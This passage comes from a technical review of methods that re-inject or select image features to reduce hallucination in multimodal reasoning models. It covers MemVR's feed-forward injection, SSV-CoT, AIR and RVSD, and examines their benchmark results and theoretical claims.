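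A bigger reservation is that the reasoning was short. R1-OneVision and Vision-R1 averaged 265 and 291 tokens per answer, so four insertions added an image roughly every 60 tokens. The original image was still nearby, with little text competing with it for attention, so counteracting distance or dilution can't explain much of the gains. The experiment also doesn't show how replay would perform over the thousands of tokens that a model like QVQ writes.

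The researchers used replay mainly as a diagnostic, then developed a training method called Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization (VAPO). It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and adjusts toward those that earn a higher reward. For each training image, GPT-5 wrote short claims, half of them false. The model had to judge whether one of these claims was true at each of 20 random points in its reasoning. It earned extra reward for correct judgments, especially late ones, but only if its final answer was also right. After training, the model sees the image once and reasons without interruption. It averaged 55.9 on the ten benchmarks, compared with 51.5 for a model trained the same way without the claims.

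Adding replay to the VAPO model did not improve its average score on six benchmarks, which was 56.0 without replay and 55.8 with it. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, its score fell by 2.4 points. Replay may therefore compensate for a weakness that training can remove. But the answers were again short, so replay could still help with longer ones.

### Choosing the moment by position

*Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) describes TVC as bringing the image back at critical stages of reasoning. That is the aim, but the midpoint of a chain, measured in tokens, may fall in the middle of an algebra step that doesn't need the image, or well after the model has miscounted something and built on the mistake. The midpoint is also unknown until the model has finished its answer, so a live system needs some other rule, such as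 showing the image again every few hundred tokens.

*Remember-R1* also objects that processing the image repeatedly takes time and memory, and that the interruptions may break up the reasoning. Pooling largely answers the first objection, at least for the size of the inserted copies. In the example above, four full copies would add 5,120 tokens to the context, but four pooled copies would add only 320. The second objection is plausible, and placing the insertions at punctuation, as in the replay experiment, is a sensible precaution. Neither that experiment nor TVC measured whether the insertions disrupted otherwise correct reasoning, though both showed a net gain.

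Neither compared different positions at inference, so there is little evidence for choosing the midpoint or four even intervals. Other methods re-inject the image when the model is uncertain, or train the model to trigger re-injection itself.

### Returning to the same patches

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Visual Tokens* that methods that put visual tokens back into the reasoning keep reusing the same static patches without modeling where to look next. A person checking a diagram, by contrast, would look at the angle in doubt, then perhaps at the label beside it.

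Their alternative, SSV-CoT, divides the image into regions before the reasoning starts. It scores each patch by its similarity to the model's representation of the question, discards the low-scoring patches and groups adjacent remaining ones into regions. By default, it keeps the four best regions and treats everything else as a fifth. Each time the model finishes a line of reasoning, a small policy network compares the model's current state with the regions and either inserts one of them or stops inserting regions. Guo and colleagues first trained this policy to select regions in order of their scores, then refined it with reinforcement learning based mainly on whether the final answer was right.

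With Qwen2-VL-7B as the base model, SSV-CoT scored 72.2 on MathVista and 23.5 on MathVision, while TVC scored 68.1 and 22.7. This isn't a fair test of the objection because the two models were trained differently. TVC learned only by imitating QVQ's chains, whereas SSV-CoT learned from more than 50,000 mathematics problems with reasoning written by GPT-4V and then went through reinforcement learning.

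A better test kept the method and the number of visual tokens fixed, and varied the inserted content and its order. These are MathVista scores.

| Inserted tokens | Random order | Learned order |
|---|---|---|
| Subset of patches | 63.1 | 65.4 |
| Regions relevant to the question | 68.0 | 72.2 |

Choosing relevant regions mattered more than choosing the order, and doing both gave the best result. This is decent evidence that selecting visual tokens helps when only a few can go back in. It is weaker evidence against TVC, which returns a coarse, pooled copy of the whole image and so avoids the risk that a subset of patches misses the important part entirely. Regions in random order also scored almost the same as TVC.

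The patches are "static" in that they are the same each time, but the language model processes a later copy in light of the question and the reasoning so far, and it can attend selectively to the result. Re-presenting the whole image therefore still allows the model to attend to a particular region, although it does nothing to make it do so.

SSV-CoT is itself more static than the criticism might suggest, because it runs the encoder once and fixes the regions before reasoning begins. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that if this first pass misses a small but decisive detail, the policy can't recover it later, and they consider dense charts and diagrams especially vulnerable. This is an awkward weakness because a second look is mainly useful for details that become important only as the reasoning develops. Using the whole image, even a pooled version, at least keeps every part of it available.

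The objection is strongest for fine detail. Pooling can blur a small label, and even a full-size copy of the original tokens lacks anything the encoder missed the first time. Tools that crop or zoom in on part of the picture also bring pixels back, and they can recover this missing detail because the model encodes the enlarged part afresh.

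## Injecting image features into the middle layers: MemVR

The methods covered so far put visual tokens back into the sequence, where they take up context and compete with the text for attention. Memory-Space Visual Retracing (MemVR) leaves the sequence unchanged. When the next word seems uncertain, it adds image features at a middle layer to the hidden state used to predict that word. In *Look Twice Before You Answer*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that MemVR reduces hallucination without training and with almost no slowdown.

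Zou and colleagues note that a model relies more on text as its answer grows, but MemVR targets a different kind of forgetting, which happens from layer to layer while the model produces a single word. In their account, the deeper layers attend mostly to text, so the image tokens hardly affect the result there.

### The feed-forward layer as a memory

MemVR changes the feed-forward step, the second of the two steps in each layer. A basic feed-forward layer multiplies its input *x* by one matrix, applies an activation function φ to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. If the first matrix consists of the vectors $k_1, \dots, k_D$ and the second of $v_1, \dots, v_D$, the whole calculation is

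$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \phi(\langle x, k_i\rangle)\, v_i$$

The dot product ⟨*x*, *k*⟩ is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. Each *k* therefore acts as a key that detects some pattern in *x*, and the layer adds the matching value *v* to the hidden state when the pattern is present. Attention also uses keys and values, but it computes them from the tokens in the sequence, whereas those in a feed-forward layer are fixed weights learned in training. The feed-forward layer also has no softmax, so its coefficients need not sum to one.

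In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested this reading on a 16-layer text model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 key–value pairs per layer. For each of 160 sampled keys, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns in those passages. The students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in layer 13 responded to text that breaks off partway through a time range, and one in layer 16 to text about television shows.

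The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues turned each value into a ranking of possible next words and checked whether the top word matched the one that followed the key's most activating passage. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing.

A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the key-value pairs in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single pair, so the layer isn't a dictionary with one entry per fact. Researchers still use the key-value interpretation, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). It also simplifies how LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model in most of the MemVR experiments, works, because that model's feed-forward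 layers use two learned vectors rather than one to set each coefficient.

### Image tokens as extra entries

Zou and colleagues treat the image tokens as additional entries in this memory. They take the projector's outputs $z_1, \dots, z_N$ and let each one serve as both key and value:

$$\Delta(z \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(\langle x, z_i\rangle)\, z_i$$

At the chosen layer, a mixture of this sum and the ordinary output replaces the ordinary output:

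$$\mathrm{FFN}'(x) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{FFN}(x) + \alpha\,\Delta(z \mid x)$$

The injection ratio, α, is between 0 and 1. Suppose an image had only three tokens, whose dot products with the hidden state were 2, 0.5 and −1. With ReLU, the retracing sum would be $2z_1 + 0.5z_2$, and the third token would contribute nothing. Attention would instead give the three tokens weights of 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04.

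The coefficients are not normalized, so α is not the image's share of the output. If an encoder cut the same picture into four times as many patches, the retracing sum would be roughly four times as large, and so would the amount injected at the same α. A value that works well for one model may therefore work badly for another, and Zou and colleagues list the choice of α among the method's main limitations. They also say α is proportional to the complexity of the image, but don't say how to measure complexity.

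The missing softmax also helps, because the image tokens don't compete with the text for weight in this sum. Position doesn't affect the sum either, so neither a long answer nor the distance to the image weakens the injected features. A second copy of the image in the context would compete with the text and be affected by position, but its hidden states can reflect the question and the reasoning. MemVR injects the same raw vectors every time, and the question and the reasoning can influence only their coefficients, through *x*.

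The sum takes little compute, because a feed-forward layer in LLaVA-1.5-7B already has 11,008 learned pairs and the image adds only 576. The injected features can also affect words after the one that triggered the injection. The layers above the injection compute their keys and values from the altered hidden state and store them in the KV cache, where later words can attend to them.

*MM-Snowball* (2026) uses the same sum and mixing formula in multi-turn conversations, where an early hallucination can lead to more. Other later methods change which features they inject.

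### Choosing the layer and the moment

MemVR decides separately for each new token whether and where to inject:

1. It starts at the lowest of a set of candidate layers and applies the model's output head to the hidden state there. The output head is the final component that normally converts the top layer's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Applied lower down, it gives a provisional prediction.
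2. It computes the normalized entropy *u* of that prediction.
3. If *u* is above a threshold γ, usually 0.75, it injects the image features into the feed-forward step of the next layer and does not inject again for this token.
4. Otherwise, it moves up one layer and repeats the test. If no layer exceeds the threshold, the token gets no injection.

The entropy measure is

$$u = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i}{\log N}$$

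where *N* is now the number of tokens in the distribution. Zou and colleagues never define this number. They take the probabilities from the output head, so the natural reading is the whole vocabulary, which has 32,000 tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but their notation would also fit a shortlist of the likeliest tokens.

The choice of *N* has a large effect on *u*. When *K* tokens are equally likely and the rest have zero probability, *u* is log *K* / log *N*, so a threshold of 0.75 corresponds to $N^{0.75}$ equally likely tokens. That is about 2,400 for a vocabulary of 32,000 and about 5.6 for a shortlist of ten. If a model assigns equal probability to six words for the object on the kitchen table, *u* is 0.17 over the full vocabulary and 0.78 over the shortlist, and only the shortlist score would trigger an injection.

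If uncertainty is measured over the whole vocabulary, MemVR would probably trigger mainly in the lower layers, where the provisional prediction hasn't taken shape yet, and almost never in the upper layers, where a working model has usually narrowed its choice to a few words. If it is measured over a shortlist, a choice between several plausible words could trigger MemVR at any layer. It would still tend to trigger early, because the search runs from the bottom layer up and stops at the first layer over the threshold.

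Zou and colleagues observed that entropy stayed high into the last layers for words such as "wooden" and "filled", but became very low from the middle layers on for words such as "with". This reasonably supports using entropy to find words that need the image. However, if the search begins below the middle layers, even "with" could exceed the threshold. MemVR would then inject at nearly every token, and the threshold would mostly determine the layer at which it injects rather than the token. Zou and colleagues don't report how often MemVR injects, which is therefore a basic fact missing from their account of the method.

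Entropy may also be an unreliable measure of uncertainty at low layers, because the output head was trained to interpret the top layer. Geva and colleagues suggest that lower layers may represent information in a different space, which would explain why their values match next words so poorly. A high-entropy prediction from a low layer could then reflect a mismatch with the output head rather than uncertainty about the image. Zou and colleagues cite research on early exit, in which a model answers from a middle layer to save time, as evidence that the output head can be applied to earlier layers without special training.

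Zou and colleagues chose the candidate layers for LLaVA-1.5-7B by dividing its 32 layers into a lower and an upper half and picking the half with the better score on MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions about perception and "cognition". Elsewhere they give layers 5 to 16 as an example. In the case they illustrate, MemVR fired at layer 8.

### The threshold and the injection ratio

Zou and colleagues varied the threshold and the injection ratio on MME. Every threshold from 0.6 to 0.95 improved the score, and values around 0.75 worked best. Injection ratios between 5% and 35% also improved it, but higher ratios lowered it. The 2024 version of *Look Twice Before You Answer* reports a best ratio of about 15%. *Thinking in Uncertainty* (2026), which injects visual features differently, found a similar limit. Its scores peaked at a strength of 0.4, then fell as the visual features began to dominate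 the representation. The ratio and strength scales aren't comparable, though, because the methods add different vectors.

MemVR still helped at a threshold of 0.95, which corresponds to about 19,000 equally likely tokens out of 32,000, or 8.9 equally likely tokens out of ten. A distribution that flat contains hardly any prediction, so at least some of MemVR's benefit comes from layers where the model has not begun to settle on a word. This does not fit well with the idea that MemVR helps by showing the image again to a model that has nearly identified what is in it.

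A variant of the method removes the fixed ratio and makes the injection stronger when the entropy is higher:

$$\alpha = 2(u - \gamma)$$

With γ at 0.75, an entropy of 0.85 gives a ratio of 2 × 0.10, or 20%. Any entropy above 0.925 gives more than 35%, and a completely flat distribution gives 50%, well into the range that did harm as a fixed setting. The variant scored almost the same as the fixed ratio, with 1894.1 against 1896.7 on MME and 65.9 against 65.2 on LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. Almost flat predictions therefore probably trigger only a minority of injections, since otherwise the variant would have injected too much.

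### Whether the choice of layer matters

Instead of searching for a layer, one can inject at the same layer for every token. The table gives MME scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B, out of 2,800. The scores for individual layers come from the 2024 version.

| Where MemVR injects | Perception | Cognition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1509.0 | 355.7 | 1864.7 |
| Layer 3 | 1508.1 | 364.6 | 1872.7 |
| Layer 7 | 1500.5 | 347.1 | 1847.6 |
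| Layer 11 | 1526.4 | 362.9 | 1889.3 |
| Layer 15 | 1529.1 | 352.1 | 1881.2 |
| Layer 19 | 1514.0 | 350.4 | 1864.3 |
| Layer 23 | 1500.3 | 357.9 | 1858.2 |
| Layer 27 | 1510.5 | 355.7 | 1866.2 |
| Layer 31 | 1510.3 | 346.4 | 1856.8 |
| Layer chosen by entropy | 1512.8 | 383.9 | 1896.7 |

Choosing the layer by entropy beat the best fixed layer by about 7 points and the ordinary model by 32. Injecting image features at four of the eight fixed layers gave lower scores than the ordinary model, and the average gain over all eight was only about 2 points. Most of the 32-point gain therefore comes from the choice of layer.

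The entropy rule leads only because of its cognition score. Layers 11, 15 and 19 all scored higher on perception. This is odd for a method that supplies visual evidence, because the cognition tasks are commonsense reasoning, arithmetic, translation and code. Three of these four tasks have only 40 questions each, and one more correct answer on any of them can add as much as 7.5 points, so the 28-point gain in cognition may come from just a few questions.

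The MME total also somewhat overstates MemVR's performance, because Zou and colleagues used the same benchmark to pick the candidate layers. It's safer to judge the method by benchmarks that weren't used for tuning.

### Results on LLaVA-1.5-7B

Zou and colleagues compared MemVR with several other training-free methods, including visual contrastive decoding (VCD). VCD runs the model on the original image and on a copy with added noise, then lowers the scores of words that the noisy image supports equally well. This should make the model less likely to choose words that come from language habits rather than from the picture. In the table, lower is better for CHAIR and higher is better for everything else. The POPE rows give accuracy averaged over the benchmark's three ways of choosing which absent objects to ask about.

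| Benchmark | Ordinary decoding | VCD | MemVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR-S | 50.0 | 48.6 | 46.6 |
| CHAIR-I | 15.4 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| POPE, COCO images | 79.8 | 82.3 | 86.9 |
| POPE, A-OKVQA images | 79.1 | 81.0 | 86.2 |
| POPE, GQA images | 79.0 | 81.2 | 85.3 |
| HallusionBench | 41.5 | 41.1 | 42.5 |
| MME | 1864.7 | 1872.9 | 1896.7 |
| MMBench | 62.8 | 54.2 | 63.8 |
| VizWiz | 50.0 | 44.9 | 51.5 |
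| MM-Vet | 31.1 | 30.2 | 32.4 |

MemVR did best in every row. The last three benchmarks test general abilities (VizWiz, for instance, contains questions blind people asked about their own photographs). VCD harmed these abilities, but MemVR did not. The comparison with VCD is imperfect, though, because VCD sampled words according to their probabilities, while MemVR always took the most likely word.

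The gains are by far the largest on POPE, at 6 to 7 points, and are mostly between 1 and 3 points elsewhere. The POPE gains depend heavily on the baseline's decoding settings, which also matter in the comparison with attention amplification.

Some of the baseline scores also differ between tables in the paper. The CHAIR results above come from the main comparison, but a second table gives the ordinary model 47.6 on CHAIR-S and 13.3 on CHAIR-I, with MemVR unchanged at 46.6 and 13.0. MemVR's gain shrinks from 3.4 points to 1.0 on CHAIR-S and from 2.4 to 0.3 on CHAIR-I. The test used 500 images at a time, so one point of CHAIR-S is five captions. MemVR's apparent improvement in recall, the share of an image's objects that a caption mentions, also shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.2.

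Similarly, MemVR's reported gain shrank between the two versions of the paper. In 2024, Zou and colleagues reported that MemVR raised LLaVA's combined score on four MME tasks, which cover the existence, number, position and color of objects, from 565.3 to 648.3. The 2025 version gives the same score for MemVR but raises the ordinary model's to 643.3, which reduces the gain from 83 points to 5, all in the position task. VCD's scores are the same in both versions. MemVR may still help, but much of its reported advantage seems to depend on which run of the ordinary model serves as the baseline.

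#### Long answers and newer models

Most of these benchmarks require only a one-word answer. On POPE, the model has to begin its answer with "yes" or "no", before it has written any text that could crowd out the image. An improvement there could come from better use of the image within one pass through the layers, which is MemVR's aim, but not from reversing a decline over a long text. It is therefore weak evidence of how MemVR would affect reasoning chains of thousands of tokens.

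The captions for CHAIR are the longest texts that Zou and colleagues scored for hallucination. LLaVA's captions averaged about 100 tokens. GLM-4V-9B, a stronger model, wrote captions more than twice as long, and MemVR made little difference to its scores. CHAIR-S fell from 40.4 to 39.4, CHAIR-I stayed at 9.0, and recall fell from 72.7 to 70.7. Since CHAIR does not penalize omissions, even the one-point drop in CHAIR-S may not be an improvement.

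GLM-4V-9B also gained little on other benchmarks. MemVR raised its MMBench score from 82.4 to 82.7 and its MME score by 9.6 points, compared with MME gains of 32 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 36 for Qwen-VL-Chat. All of these models are now old, and none was built to reason at length before answering.

#### Speed

On an 80-token answer, LLaVA-1.5-7B took 65.7 milliseconds per token with ordinary decoding, 68.3 with MemVR and 144.6 with VCD, which runs the model twice. MemVR increased memory use by less than 1%. Its speed relative to ordinary decoding varied with answer length, from 1% faster on 20-token answers to 11% slower on 50-token answers.

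Zou and colleagues attribute the small overhead to the trigger, since a confident model needs no injection. But MemVR has to compute a provisional prediction at each layer it tests, even when it injects nothing. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, applying the output head takes about two-thirds as many multiplications as running a whole layer, so testing 31 layers would add about 60% to the arithmetic for each token. Running time isn't exactly proportional to arithmetic, but an overhead of 4% suggests that MemVR usually tests only a few layers, possibly because it injects early or because the set of candidate layers is small.

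### Is the image content responsible?

The scratchpad effect that Zhang and colleagues found with white images raises the concern that adding vectors to a hidden state might also help for reasons unrelated to what the vectors depict. Zou and colleagues ran two relevant tests. In one, they injected text features, image features, or both, and found that injecting only the image features helped most. This makes it unlikely that just any extra input from the prompt would help as much.

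The other test, in the 2024 version, mixed increasing amounts of random noise into the visual features. Both MME scores declined, and with heavy noise they fell well below the ordinary model's. If the noise went only into the injected features, the decline shows that their content matters, at least in that bad vectors do harm. If it also went into the original image tokens, the scores would have declined even without MemVR.

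Features from a different photograph would have been a better control than noise. They have the same general statistics as the correct features but come from the wrong scene, so a model that uses the injected evidence should make mistakes that match the wrong photograph.

### The theoretical argument

Zou and colleagues also offer a proof that MemVR should reduce hallucination, using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They argue that information about the image fades from layer to layer, that injection restores it, and that having more of it in the hidden state makes the answer more certain and more accurate.

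The MemVR paper uses the data-processing inequality to explain why image information fades. If *B* depends on *A*, and *C* is computed from *B* alone, then *C* cannot contain more information about *A* than *B* does. Each layer computes its hidden states from those of the layer below, so information about the image can only stay the same or decrease from one layer to the next.

This holds for the hidden states of the whole sequence. But the model predicts the next word from a single position, and at every layer that position also takes in information from the image positions through attention. If the prompt about the cups ends with "Answer:", the vector for the colon enters the first layer with no information about the photograph, since it would be the same for any picture. By the last layer, the position must contain enough information to produce "three". Its information about the image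 has therefore increased with depth, and the inequality gives no reason to think that it later decreases.

The image tokens themselves can lose detail as they pass through the layers. Attention at layer 20 has access only to image tokens that have already been through 20 layers of processing. MemVR makes the projector's original output available again. This is a more plausible benefit than the one in the proof, but how much useful detail the tokens lose would have to be measured.

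The next step of the proof is that injection can only add information, because the new hidden state supposedly retains everything in the old one. Mixing two vectors doesn't guarantee that. Suppose one number in the feed-forward output is *s*, which is +1 if there is a cup in the corner and −1 if there isn't, and the retracing sum contributes −9*s* to the same number. With an injection ratio of 10%, the result is 0.9*s* − 0.9*s* = 0, so that number no longer carries information about the cup. Exact cancellation is unlikely in vectors with thousands of entries, but the proof needs an assumption to exclude it. The factor 1 − α also weakens the layer's own output, and the harm done by ratios above 35% suggests that this weakening can outweigh the benefit of the image features.

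Another problem with the formal version is that its inequality is only trivially true. It measures the information that the hidden state carries about the image features *given the model's input*, which Zou and colleagues define as the text tokens and the image tokens together. Since the image tokens consist of those features, the hidden state can't add any information about them. The quantity is therefore zero both before and after injection.

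The argument depends most on its last step, which infers a better answer from more information about the image. Zou and colleagues state without justification that the hidden state's information about the answer is proportional to its information about the image. This need not be true, since a hidden state could gain a full description of the wallpaper and be no better for counting cups. Even relevant information helps only if the remaining layers can use it. A final theorem shows that MemVR improves a trade-off between compressing the input and predicting the answer, but only if prediction is given enough weight and injection is assumed to add information about the answer, which is the claim in dispute.

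Zou and colleagues illustrate the argument with an example in which entropy drops after the injection at layer 8. Lower entropy means the model is more confident, but it can be confident in a wrong answer, so the evidence for MemVR has to come from the benchmark results.

### Whether a middle layer can read the projector's output

The projector learned to produce vectors that work as input to the first layer. MemVR uses the same vectors as keys and values in the middle layers, and it isn't obvious that they work in either role.

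As keys, the image vectors have to produce a large dot product with the hidden state when a patch is relevant. In attention, the model multiplies hidden states by matrices trained to make a high score meaningful before comparing them. MemVR compares a middle-layer hidden state directly with a projector output, and nothing in training made that comparison meaningful. As values, the vectors have to push the hidden state in a direction that the layers above can interpret, although those layers have never received a raw image token at that point.

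There are some reasons for optimism. Because of the residual stream, a hidden state at layer 10 is a sum that still includes the vector fed into the first layer. At the image positions, that vector is the projector's output, so the upper layers already process hidden states that contain it as one component among many. Geva and colleagues also found signs that some intermediate layers share a similar space with the upper ones, although their model handled only text. MME scores vary widely with the choice of fixed layer, which is at least consistent with the vectors fitting some layers better than others, though most of these differences are small enough to be noise.

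A direct test would check which patches receive the largest coefficients. If the model is about to write the number of cups, those should be patches showing the table. Zou and colleagues don't report this. *Thinking in Uncertainty* provides the closest evidence. It compares attention maps and reports that its own method, LEAD, directed more attention to the regions relevant to the question than MemVR did. However, this comparison comes from a paper proposing a competing method, and it measures attention after injection rather than the coefficients.

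The 2024 version describes separate functions for turning image features into keys and values, but sets both equal to the existing projector. The method therefore adds no trainable parameters that could learn to translate between layers. Replacing these functions with small trained matrices might improve the fit, but the method would then require training.

### Where MemVR fails

Zou and colleagues collected failures from three MME tasks on which MemVR did worse than the ordinary model: recognizing celebrities, scenes and landmarks. They describe two types. In the first, the ordinary model answers correctly but MemVR answers incorrectly, which they attribute to the injected tokens disrupting processing when the original image features were already sufficient. In the second, both answer incorrectly because the image is too complex or the model lacks the necessary knowledge.

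Only the first type is a drawback of the method, and the paper doesn't report how often it occurs. It shows that the trigger can fire when the image features aren't needed, as one would expect if high entropy in a lower layer often means only that the model hasn't finished its computation.

Two of the three tasks involve naming a face or a place, which may not be a coincidence. The model has to see the face, but it recalls the name from its training. If feed-forward layers store such facts, as the key–value reading implies, then MemVR interferes with this recall when it scales down a feed-forward layer's output to make room for the image. This can't be the whole explanation, because one of the paper's successful examples involves naming a landmark. The ordinary LLaVA model placed an aerial photograph of Diamond Head on the Na Pali Coast, which is on a different Hawaiian island, but with MemVR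 it named the crater correctly.

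## Choosing which image features to inject

MemVR's retracing sum includes every image token, regardless of which part of the picture the next word is about. Background patches usually get small coefficients, but there are many of them, and no softmax limits their total. Suppose 20 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens show the cups and get a coefficient of 1 each, while the other 556 show walls and floor and get 0.1 each. The cups then have a total weight of 20 and the background 55.6. Background vectors that point in different directions partly cancel, but those from a plain wall are similar and add up. This could disturb an answer that was already correct, as in some of the failures Zou and colleagues collected.

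*SeeMe* (2026) warns that aggressively suppressing image tokens can discard useful evidence. Three other methods from 2026 try to be more selective about what they add to the hidden states, and they differ in what guides the selection.

### Crops that match the picture's distinctive parts

In *Look Carefully*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared LLaVA-1.5-7B's hidden states with different image tokens. Tokens from the main objects were consistently more similar to the hidden states than background tokens, and the image as a whole fell in between. The team concluded that injecting the whole image dilutes the important parts. This also implies that MemVR's coefficients, which depend on a similar comparison, already favor the main objects somewhat.

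Their method, adaptive visual reinforcement (AIR), has four steps:

1. It averages the hidden states at the 576 image positions and keeps the 100 that lie farthest from this average. Repetitive background should mostly drop out.
2. It cuts the image into 12 crops and computes a set of tokens for each.
3. It measures how well each crop's tokens match the 100 retained ones, and selects the crops that match closely enough.
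4. It adds the selected crops' tokens, $\tilde{Z}$, to the feed-forward step:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(H \mid \tilde{Z}) = \mathrm{FFN}(H) + \phi(H'\tilde{Z}^{\top})\,\tilde{Z}$$

Here *H* denotes the hidden states and *H′* the 100 retained ones. Unlike MemVR, AIR injects image features without scaling down the ordinary output.

Step 3 matches the retained tokens to a crop's tokens using optimal transport, which finds the way to move one set of weights onto another with the smallest average distance. Each retained token sends an equal share of the weight, and each crop token receives an equal share. The distance between two tokens is one minus their cosine similarity. Suppose there are two tokens on each side. In crop A, each retained token is close to a different crop token (distance 0.1) and far from the other (distance 0.9). In crop B, all four distances are 0.5. The four distances average 0.5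 for both crops, but optimal transport uses only the close pairs in crop A, so crop A's overall distance is 0.1 and crop B's is 0.5. AIR selects crops with an overall distance of at most 0.06, which means that the matched tokens must have an average cosine similarity of at least 0.94.

Optimal transport doesn't always separate two different crops more widely than the average cost does, although Zhu and colleagues offer a proof that it does. For example, if all four costs in crop B were 0.1, both crops would have a transport distance of 0.1, while their average costs would be 0.5 and 0.1.

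A more serious concern is that AIR may choose crops without regard to the question. The paper describes matching crops to the hidden states, but its formulas use only those at the image positions, which come before the question and so can't depend on it. If the code follows the formulas, AIR selects crops for how well they represent the picture, not for how much they matter to the next word.

The formulas also suggest that AIR adds the crop features at the retained image positions, rather than at the position that predicts the next word, as MemVR does. Later words would then pick up these features through attention in the layers above. This would fit the results for different layer ranges. In LLaVA, which has 32 layers, every range that started between layers 16 and 28 reduced hallucination, and 26–32 gave the lowest CHAIR-S. Starting at layer 30 gave exactly the same scores as the ordinary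 model.

#### What each part adds

On 500 captions of up to 64 tokens, AIR lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-S from 22.0 to 18.4, a difference of 18 captions, and its CHAIR-I from 6.7 to 5.7. A separate ablation of token reduction and crop selection gives a CHAIR-S of 22.7 with neither, 22.3 with one, 20.2 with the other and 19.8 with both. The paper is inconsistent about which has the larger effect, since it is token reduction in the table but crop selection in the text. It is also unclear whether the model with neither component injects the whole image or nothing.

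The controls are more informative.

| Injected into LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.0 | 6.7 |
| Randomly chosen crops | 22.3 | 6.9 |
| Selected crops with added noise | 24.5 | 7.9 |
| Average of all visual features | 20.8 | 6.4 |
| Selected crops (AIR) | 18.4 | 5.7 |

Random crops did not help, so AIR's gain doesn't come just from adding more image features. This is the section's best evidence that the choice of features matters. However, an average of all visual features achieved a third of AIR's improvement in CHAIR-S, though the paper's text wrongly describes the average as worse than the ordinary model. An average doesn't record where anything is, so part of the benefit seems to come from a general summary of the scene.

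Two further tests varied how selective AIR is. Loosening the matching threshold eventually increased hallucination, as expected if irrelevant crops are harmful. But for LLaVA, retaining more tokens in step 1 steadily reduced hallucination, which doesn't fit well with the claim that the model benefits from discarding them. For Qwen-VL-Chat, retaining a moderate number worked best.

### Tokens the model has set aside

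*RVSD* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) selects image features based on the word being written, which AIR does not do. Its method, retrieval vision sparse decoding, first reduces the number of image tokens the model attends to, then brings some of the others back when the model is uncertain. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, 192 of the 576 image tokens stay active and the other 384 go into a memory bank.

At each step, RVSD chooses the active tokens based on which image tokens the answer so far attends to, giving more weight to words with large hidden states in the last layer. Liu and colleagues don't explain how it chooses them for the first word, when there is no answer yet. This matters for POPE because the first word is normally the whole answer.

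The trigger works like MemVR's, with layers 6 to 27 as candidates and an entropy threshold of 0.75, but Liu and colleagues do specify that they measure entropy over the whole vocabulary. At the layer where the trigger fires, RVSD scores each token in the bank by its dot product with the current hidden state, converts the scores into weights with a softmax, and keeps the 128 highest. If $w_j$ is the weight of token $z_j$, the retrieved signal is proportional to

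$$\sum_j w_j^2\,\langle x, z_j\rangle\, z_j$$

The weight appears squared because RVSD uses the weighted tokens as both keys and values, so a token with twice the weight counts four times as much, before accounting for the dot product. RVSD then rescales the signal and mixes it with the hidden state leaving the layer, using 20% signal and 80% hidden state. MemVR mixes its signal only with the feed-forward output.

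#### Cost and results

RVSD took 62.0 milliseconds per token, compared with 61.9 for the ordinary model, because attending to fewer image tokens saves about as much time as retrieval adds. It also reduced arithmetic by 15.6% and the wait for the first token by 20%.

For longer captions, CHAIR-S fell from 52.8 to 38.4 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 35.8 to 26.2 in LLaVA-NeXT, a version that handles larger images. Recall fell by 2.9 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so a little of its improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects, but recall rose by 4.2 points in LLaVA-NeXT. Qwen-VL also improved, from 2.8 to 1.2, although its captions averaged only about five words and so had few chances to contain errors.

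Liu and colleagues tested the two components on MME with LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Version | Perception | Cognition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RVSD | 1511.4 | 371.8 | 1883.2 |
| Without sparsity | 1514.6 | 357.5 | 1872.1 |
| Without retrieval | 1520.4 | 348.2 | 1868.6 |

Retrieval added 14.6 points in total but lowered the perception score. The whole gain came from cognition, as did most of MemVR's, and a few cognition questions can account for a gain that size. The version without retrieval is also missing two-thirds of its image tokens, so retrieval is partly restoring evidence that RVSD removed.

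The POPE results are harder to explain. On the hardest questions, which ask about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, RVSD raised LLaVA's accuracy from 75.8% to 84.7%. Yet the retrieval settings barely affected accuracy. Changing the injection ratio from 5% to 50% moved it by at most 0.3 points, and changing the entropy threshold or the number of retrieved tokens moved it by 0.1 points.

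Keeping all 576 image tokens active gave 85.0%, slightly better than the default. By the paper's definition, the memory bank is then empty, so RVSD should behave just like the ordinary model, which scored 75.8%. Perhaps the code lets active tokens stay in the bank. Otherwise, most of the 8.9-point gain must come from something other than sparsity and retrieval, even though Liu and colleagues report using the same sampling settings for every method.

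### Turning the hidden state toward its context

Both AIR and RVSD add a term to the network's output, which can change the size of a hidden state as well as its direction. Du, Zhan and Yang (2026) change only the direction in *ROT*. They say MemVR "overwrites intermediate hidden states" and call this "rigid state substitution".

At an injection ratio of 15%, MemVR mixes image features with 85% of the feed-forward output, and the layer then adds this mixture to a hidden state that MemVR hasn't altered. MemVR can be criticized for not controlling the size of what it adds, which grows with the number of image tokens.

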